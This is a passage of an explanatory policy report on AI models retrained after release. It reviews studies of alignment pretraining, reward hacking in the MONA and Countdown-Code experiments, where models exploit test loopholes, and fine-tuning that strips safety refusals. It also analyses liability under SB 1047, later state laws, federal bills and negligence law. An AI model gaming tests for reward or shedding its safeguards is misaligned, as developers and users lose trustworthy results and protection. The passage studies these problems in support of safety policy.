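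Some researchers have tried to make good behaviour last by teaching it early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. On multiple-choice questions about such situations, the model chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. Both models then received the same conversation and safety training. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose the bad option 9% of the time and the second 34%. The benefit lasted, but this further training used examples and pairs of better and worse answers, not the kind of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for completing tasks.

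OpenAI's researchers added that stage in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. They trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini: one on Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, one on the same group's documents about bad AIs, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

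On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared. The versions trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs did about equally well in most of the chat tests, and the "bad" version did better in one. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents.

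This is the closest experiment so far to a company retraining an open model for a new purpose, but it is only one experiment, and OpenAI calls it preliminary. It used 340 million tokens of one kind of document, while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion across both stages of their training. The effects of earlier or more varied training might last longer.

Kutasov and colleagues had a better result. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning. The three kept their advantage over the fourth. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training had also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its reward encourages cheating.

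Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theory that helps explain why the direction of the new reward matters so much. They consider reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose the model can approach a request in several ways. If training runs to its optimum, the probability of each approach changes from p to

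p′ = p · exp(g / β) / Z

where g is how often the approach earns the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If safe and unsafe approaches earn the reward equally often, both grow by the same factor and the balance between them stays the same.

Now suppose a model cheats 10% of the time, cheating always earns the reward, and honest work earns it half the time. With β at 0.25, the share of cheating becomes

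0.1 · e⁴ / (0.1 · e⁴ + 0.9 · e²) ≈ 45%

With β at 0.1 it becomes 94%. The developer's training determined the initial 10%, but the modifier chooses both the reward and β.

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after further training, using five sets of harmful requests. On average, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered the share of harmful answers by about 3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, raised it by about 25 points. The results on the largest set, which has 1,000 requests, are less reassuring than the average.

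| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
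| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (two methods) | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |

The big improvements came from a mathematics model that initially answered most harmful requests. The "Instruct" models, which started out much safer, got slightly or moderately worse. Reinforcement learning still damaged safety far less than supervised fine-tuning did in the 32-billion-parameter model. But the comparison included only two supervised models, which other teams had trained on different data.

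The penalty probably had little to do with the result. Cho and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.0001 or 0.001, so low that the formula would allow enormous changes to the models if the reward favoured unsafe answers. A more likely reason the models stayed fairly safe is that getting sums right has little to do with answering harmful requests. Stopping the training early may also have helped. A reward for making sales or breaking into computers might do more harm to safety.

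Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to calculate which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Developers could eventually use a similar method to estimate which of a model's habits a particular reward would erode, but they can't know in advance which reward a modifier will choose.

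### Modifiers who want a reliable product

Many modifiers have their own reasons to follow process rules. A company that trains a coding assistant wants working programs, and a model that learns to cheat on its tests doesn't write them, though the company may not notice. In the MONA coding experiment, the cheating model earned more reward than the honest one, so anyone who watched only the training score would have picked the wrong model. A separate set of tests, not used to calculate the reward, would have revealed the problem.

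Some useful rules take almost no effort to follow. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested one called inoculation prompting on two small Qwen models that solved arithmetic puzzles. During training, the prompt included a line that pointed the models towards a loophole in the test. They used the loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the line. The cheating seems to have become tied to that line. This helps someone who modifies a model in good faith, but the model can still cheat, and a user who adds a similar line might bring the cheating back.

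A modifier can also put safety into the reward. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards a model for correctly refusing or answering each request, based on whether the request is labelled harmful, and adds a second reward for helpfulness so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model that has had safety training before relearns it faster than one that hasn't, so a company that has weakened this training by accident may find a short refresher at the end is enough.

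Designing the refresher is getting easier as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A small company could afford to use them, but they reduce problems that already have good public tests, so the company could still miss a problem that nobody has learned to measure.

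Modifiers are much less likely to adopt a rule that lowers their model's performance. MONA gives up reward by design, and a company that used it could lose customers to a competitor that didn't. Its developers also advise against using it for current systems, so modifiers probably won't adopt it voluntarily for now.

### Training libraries and their defaults

Few modifiers write their training software from scratch, so the developers of popular libraries influence many training runs, including those of people who have never thought about process rules. *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents one such library, from the company Lexsi Labs. It offers a common interface to two existing training libraries, TRL and Unsloth, and covers both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Users can combine rewards based on fixed rules with rewards from a trained model, and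 run standard or custom evaluations in the same program.

AlignTune thus already has the parts that a process rule would need. By default, a library like this could test refusals before and after every run and warn the user if the model got worse. It could also automatically keep some evaluation tasks out of the reward and set β high enough to limit how far a model drifts. But users could change these defaults in a line of code or choose a different library.

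For newer methods, someone first has to write usable code. Google DeepMind published its code for the camera experiment as a reference implementation of MONA. Library authors can start from that code, but the experiment uses a grid with two blocks, and training a large language model is far more complex.

### Hosted fine-tuning services

A hosted fine-tuning service runs the training on its own machines, so it can enforce rules that users of a training library could ignore. Thinking Machines Lab launched one such service for open-weight models, Tinker, in 2025. Customers write their own training code, and the company supplies the computing.

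A fine-tuning service could forbid certain rewards in its terms, check the training data, and test each model before and after the job. It could also keep a record of the training. A hospital buying a fine-tuned model, for instance, could use that record to check whether the seller had followed a rule about the training process, which it couldn't tell from the weights alone.

How much the service can check depends on who calculates the reward. If the service's own software calculates it, the service can see exactly what the customer is rewarding. If the customer's program calculates it and sends only the scores, the service can see which answers scored well but has to guess why. Requiring customers to submit their grading code would solve this, but many companies would object because the code could reveal a lot about their business.

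A customer who dislikes a training service's terms can rent ordinary servers and train the model themselves. That is much harder with the largest models, so services would have more influence over how people retrain those. But if a service lets customers download the retrained model, its rules cover only the training it ran.

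## Should the law look to the developer, the modifier or both?

American legislators have mostly placed legal duties for AI models on the original developer. In Europe, someone who modifies a model can become responsible for the result, usually once the modification uses a third of the original training compute. The choice between them matters most when a modifier removes a safeguard with very little computing and someone later gets hurt. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, dealt with this case in detail. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

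### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

According to AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to it.

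Those duties concerned "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable such harm. It had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Its safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which under the bill included removing safeguards. A worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss would have been an obvious way to comply.

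Legislators moved the line between developer and modifier at least twice. At first, only an entirely independently trained model escaped being a derivative, so Meta could have remained answerable for a version of Llama that another company had trained far more than Meta had. An amendment quoted by Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, passed responsibility to the modifier once fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original compute. The final bill used the fixed figure instead. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the two rules nearly agree:

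0.25 × 10²⁶ = 2.5 × 10²⁵

For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the 25% rule would have set the threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁶, more than eight times the fixed figure. The final version therefore released the largest models' developers from responsibility at a lower threshold.

The final text also defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy trained further with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals, which was probably a drafting mistake. An earlier analysis by a California State Assembly committee gives the compute limit for new covered models with no cost condition, so legislators seem to have added the $10 million later. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* treats a fine-tuned model as a derivative unless it passes the compute limit. A court would have had to choose between the bill's wording and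 its apparent purpose.

If Ana had removed a covered model's refusals with a small fine-tuning run, SB 1047 would have given her no duties as a developer. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm from versions like hers. Under the European rule, she would probably have no duties as a provider either, but the consequences for the original developer would be less direct.

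### Why open-model developers objected

SB 1047 would have judged all developers by what they did to prevent harm from derivatives, including those that had published their weights and could no longer control how people modified them. Slater (2026) argues more broadly in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that safety proposals too often assume one company controls distribution and can govern what happens downstream.

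Some critics described SB 1047 as a ban, and one of them, Ball, claimed it would "outlaw open models". *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* replies that most open models are derivatives and would have had no requirements. If someone started with Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Meta would have been responsible for the safety of the resulting model. This is a good answer for the thousands of people who fine-tune models, but it doesn't help Meta, which was being asked to accept the risk.

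Several limits made the bill's burden smaller than critics sometimes suggested. The developer had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under its own control. Critical harm excluded harm enabled by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to a marginal-risk test. Zvi explains that the state's Attorney General could seek a fine only if the developer had failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise, the Attorney General could only ask a court to order the developer to comply.

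Even with these limits, people disagree about what reasonable care would require. If a developer knows that a determined modifier can undo its refusal training, and its model would be very dangerous without refusals, the only reasonable precautions left may be to filter the training data or keep the weights private. Supporters of control at release would welcome that result. For a company whose business depends on publishing weights, it could amount to the ban that critics feared, at least for its most capable models.

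Developers would also find it hard to comply with a rule that requires them to attribute harm to their models. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that a derivative's actions could be traced to that derivative, but the developer of an open model has no usage logs to trace them with.

Later debates in California went better for open-source developers. Slater reports that developers identified where draft laws didn't fit the way they work, and persuaded legislators to make changes that preserved both openness and the safety goals. He adds that this takes technical and legal expertise, which many volunteer projects lack.

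### What California and New York enacted

California replaced the vetoed bill with SB 53 in 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the law and that legislators traded away liability provisions. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents. It does not impose a general duty on them to take reasonable care over what other people's derivatives of their models do.

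SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. But on the most natural reading, a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computing themselves. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it, and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model has had

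9 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

This is above the threshold, but neither company crossed it alone, so both could argue that they are not frontier developers. The law requires a frontier developer to publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model, but Ana's small run would not make her a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar structure. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank FPF, explains that both states regulate "frontier developers" and use a company's revenue only to identify the "large" ones. A federal draft from June 2026 would go further and exclude any developer with gross revenue of $50 million or less. This would spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but it would also exclude nearly everyone who publishes stripped models, however dangerous the original was.

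### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act as the main contenders in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The article doesn't discuss people who modify released weights, so the effect on them has to be inferred from how each bill operates.

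The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an answer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". It defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or started to. The second company in the earlier example could therefore become a frontier developer, because its training took the model over the threshold.

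It's less clear what would happen if the original model were already above the threshold. Someone who substantially modified it, even with little computing, could be said to have trained a frontier model, but they could reply that the original developer trained it and they only changed it. Much would depend on whether removing refusals counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the bill could apply to a hobbyist. If only large amounts of training count, the bill would miss the same changes that Europe's compute threshold misses, those that need little computing.

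*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that, in the July version, a substantial modification prompts a new transparency report, and that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. They therefore couldn't respond if developers learned to make dangerous models with less computing. The bill text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts fine-tuning and modification as AI development spending, but it provides for outside assessments of "very large" frontier developers, so a small modifier wouldn't face those assessments even if it had to file a report. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

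The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Approval is a strong check on the original release, particularly if the reviewers assume that someone will remove the model's safety constraints. But requiring separate approval for every modified version would leave the regulator with many thousands of applications, while exempting them all would let a company add dangerous abilities to an approved model and publish it. A workable licence would therefore need a test for when a derivative counts as a new model, which the Commission's guidelines tried to provide using compute.

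The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The evaluators could insist on fine-tuning tests before a company published any weights, but they would have no control over later modifications, and an emergency order could not recall downloaded copies.

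Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule suits cases where an agent breaks into another company's computers while doing routine work, but not deliberate misuse, because a model stripped of its safeguards that attacks a hospital on its user's orders is doing what the user intended. The rule is harder to apply when a company's careless fine-tuning makes an agent start breaking into systems. The action is unintended, but the original developer and the company could each say that the model was the other's.

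| Proposal | Main control | Effect when a third party modifies released weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Transparency reports, safety frameworks, emergency orders | Original training and substantial modifications count together, so the modifier may become a frontier developer |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on whether a derivative counts as a new model that needs approval |
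| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests before use, power to block release, liability | Tests could anticipate modification; liability for unintended actions depends on whose model the derivative is |

All three would have another difficulty with open weights, because most leading open models come from Chinese companies and an American regulator can't put evaluators inside Moonshot's offices in Beijing. If an American company modifies a Moonshot model and sells access to it, that company may be the only one in the chain that a US court can easily reach. A law that covered only the original developer would miss that company, which is a strong argument for giving commercial modifiers some duties of their own.

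### When a duty on one party lowers safety

Putting the duty only on modifiers can make things worse, even if they obey. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. The players move in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
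2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with safety level β₀, or drops out.
4. The specialist raises the safety level to β₁, or drops out.
5. They divide the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β₁. The developer receives a share δ, and each side pays for its own safety work. The payoffs are

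developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how much safety work costs. Because the costs are quadratic, each improvement costs more than the last, so sharing the work costs less than leaving it all to one side.

Suppose r is 2, both cost constants are 1, and the revenue split is fixed at half each. The developer's payoff is then β₁ − β₀², and the specialist's is β₁ minus the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each side adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each side's payoff is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

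Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, which it already exceeds, and requires nothing of the developer. This law would make the product less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 even if the developer does no safety work. Doing none would give the developer a payoff of 0.8, which beats 0.75, so it stops. The specialist then has to do all the work, and its payoff falls to 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. That is still better than dropping out, so it complies, and the product's safety falls to 0.8.

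| Rule | Developer's safety work | Safety of the product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | About 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

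With these numbers, a minimum on the specialist alone has no effect below 0.75, lowers safety between 0.75 and 1, and raises safety above 1. In that last case, though, the developer does just enough work to keep the specialist from dropping out and takes almost all the profit. Duties on both work best because each side can rely on the other to do its part, so the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation.

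Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with one developer and three specialists, where performance mattered as well as safety. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields and in total. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevented this. They show that a weak duty on specialists can backfire in a wide range of cases, provided that, without the law, the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit.

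The model describes a company like Databricks or a hospital supplier fairly well. It describes an anonymous modifier badly, for several reasons:

- **Enforcement.** The model assumes strict penalties for anyone who misses the minimum. A regulator can't fine someone it can't identify, so a duty on an anonymous modifier may have no effect on them.
- **Direction.** The specialist can only keep or raise the safety level it receives. Someone who strips refusals lowers it, and the model doesn't allow that move.
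- **Motive.** Both sides earn more from a safer product. A modifier who advertises a model that never refuses earns more from a less safe one.
- **Payment.** The two sides bargain over revenue, but Ana can download a model without paying or even contacting its developer. If δ is zero, the developer's payoff is −c₀β₀², so the model predicts that it would do no safety work even without regulation. Real developers do some, presumably because they care about their reputation, their hosted services or the harm itself.
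- **Dropping out.** In the game, the product disappears if the modifier gives up. Once weights are public, another modifier can take over.

The main worry about placing a duty only on anonymous modifiers is that it would be useless. It could also do harm if it let the original developer argue that everything after release was someone else's responsibility. The developer might then spend less on filtering and testing, much as it does in the game.

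### Negligence and foreseeable modification

An injured person can sue without a federal AI law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of SB 1047 cites the state's rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their failure to use ordinary care. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury.

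A developer would probably argue that the modifier broke the chain of causation. American courts often accept this argument when a third party's act was extraordinary, but they are less likely to accept it when the act was foreseeable, especially if the risk of that act was the reason to take care. Stripping an open model's refusals is foreseeable, since people have already published thousands of stripped models.

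Courts have faced a similar problem when someone removes or disables a machine's safety guard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a safe design that the customer had substantially altered. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed. The same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of a foreseeable modification. California is stricter with manufacturers. They generally escape liability because of a later modification only if they show that the modification was so extraordinary that they couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

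These cases are imperfect guides, partly because it is unsettled whether courts would treat freely published weights as a product. But they suggest that a developer has a duty to warn companies that ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards, and a separate duty to design the model so that removing the safeguards does less harm. A warning takes little effort and could prevent many accidents. It would not protect the victims of a modifier who removes refusals on purpose, so their claims would mostly depend on the design.

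Foreseeing a modification doesn't make the developer liable for everything that follows. It still has to have failed to take a reasonable precaution. Judges sometimes explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would prevent. The data filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment cost 0.83% as much computing as training the model. If a filter cost the same share of a $100 million training run, B would be $830,000. If it reduced the chance of a $500 million loss by 0.2 percentage points, P × L would be $1 million, and leaving it out would look negligent. Nobody has measured that probability, though, and a filter that damaged the model's useful knowledge would cost much more than the computing.

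The victim would also have to show that the release made a difference. If the attacker could easily have used another open model, the developer would argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Courts would treat this dispute over marginal risk as a question of causation. The victim usually has to produce the evidence, but may not know which model the attacker used.

Several proposals would change these rules. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care in federal law but override state AI laws. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, a bipartisan group of senators wants both the makers and the users of advanced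 models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse them. Making both liable means the law need not pick one culprit in advance. But victims would mostly sue the original developer, since it has money and is easy to find. A law could reduce this problem by limiting each party's liability to the risk it added, though Hacker and Holweg's side-by-side tests show how hard it would be to divide responsibility for a stripped model.

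### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, especially through rules that require permission before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections anyway.

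The case for protecting weights as speech starts with *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights partly for the same reason, so that others can study and build on their work. But nobody can read an idea from a list of a trillion numbers, as a programmer can from source code, and weights are also closer to a working machine. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code could be speech but gave the government more room to regulate what the code does. A rule about weights might survive on that basis if it targeted a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, and did not restrict opinions.

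The question affects the three federal bills differently. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is the most vulnerable, because a developer would need permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to decide quickly, allow prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the censor. A regulator could adopt similar rules for weights, but testing what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning may take longer than a short deadline allows. Liability after an injury raises fewer problems because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing, although the threat of a very large award could still discourage them.

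A modifier who publishes a derivative would have much the same claim to First Amendment protection as the original developer. The claim might be stronger if she removed the model's refusals because she considers them censorship, since she would be making a point about what models should be allowed to say. Someone who removes a model's refusals in private and uses it to hack a company would have almost no claim, because the First Amendment doesn't protect computer crime, even if the weights count as speech.
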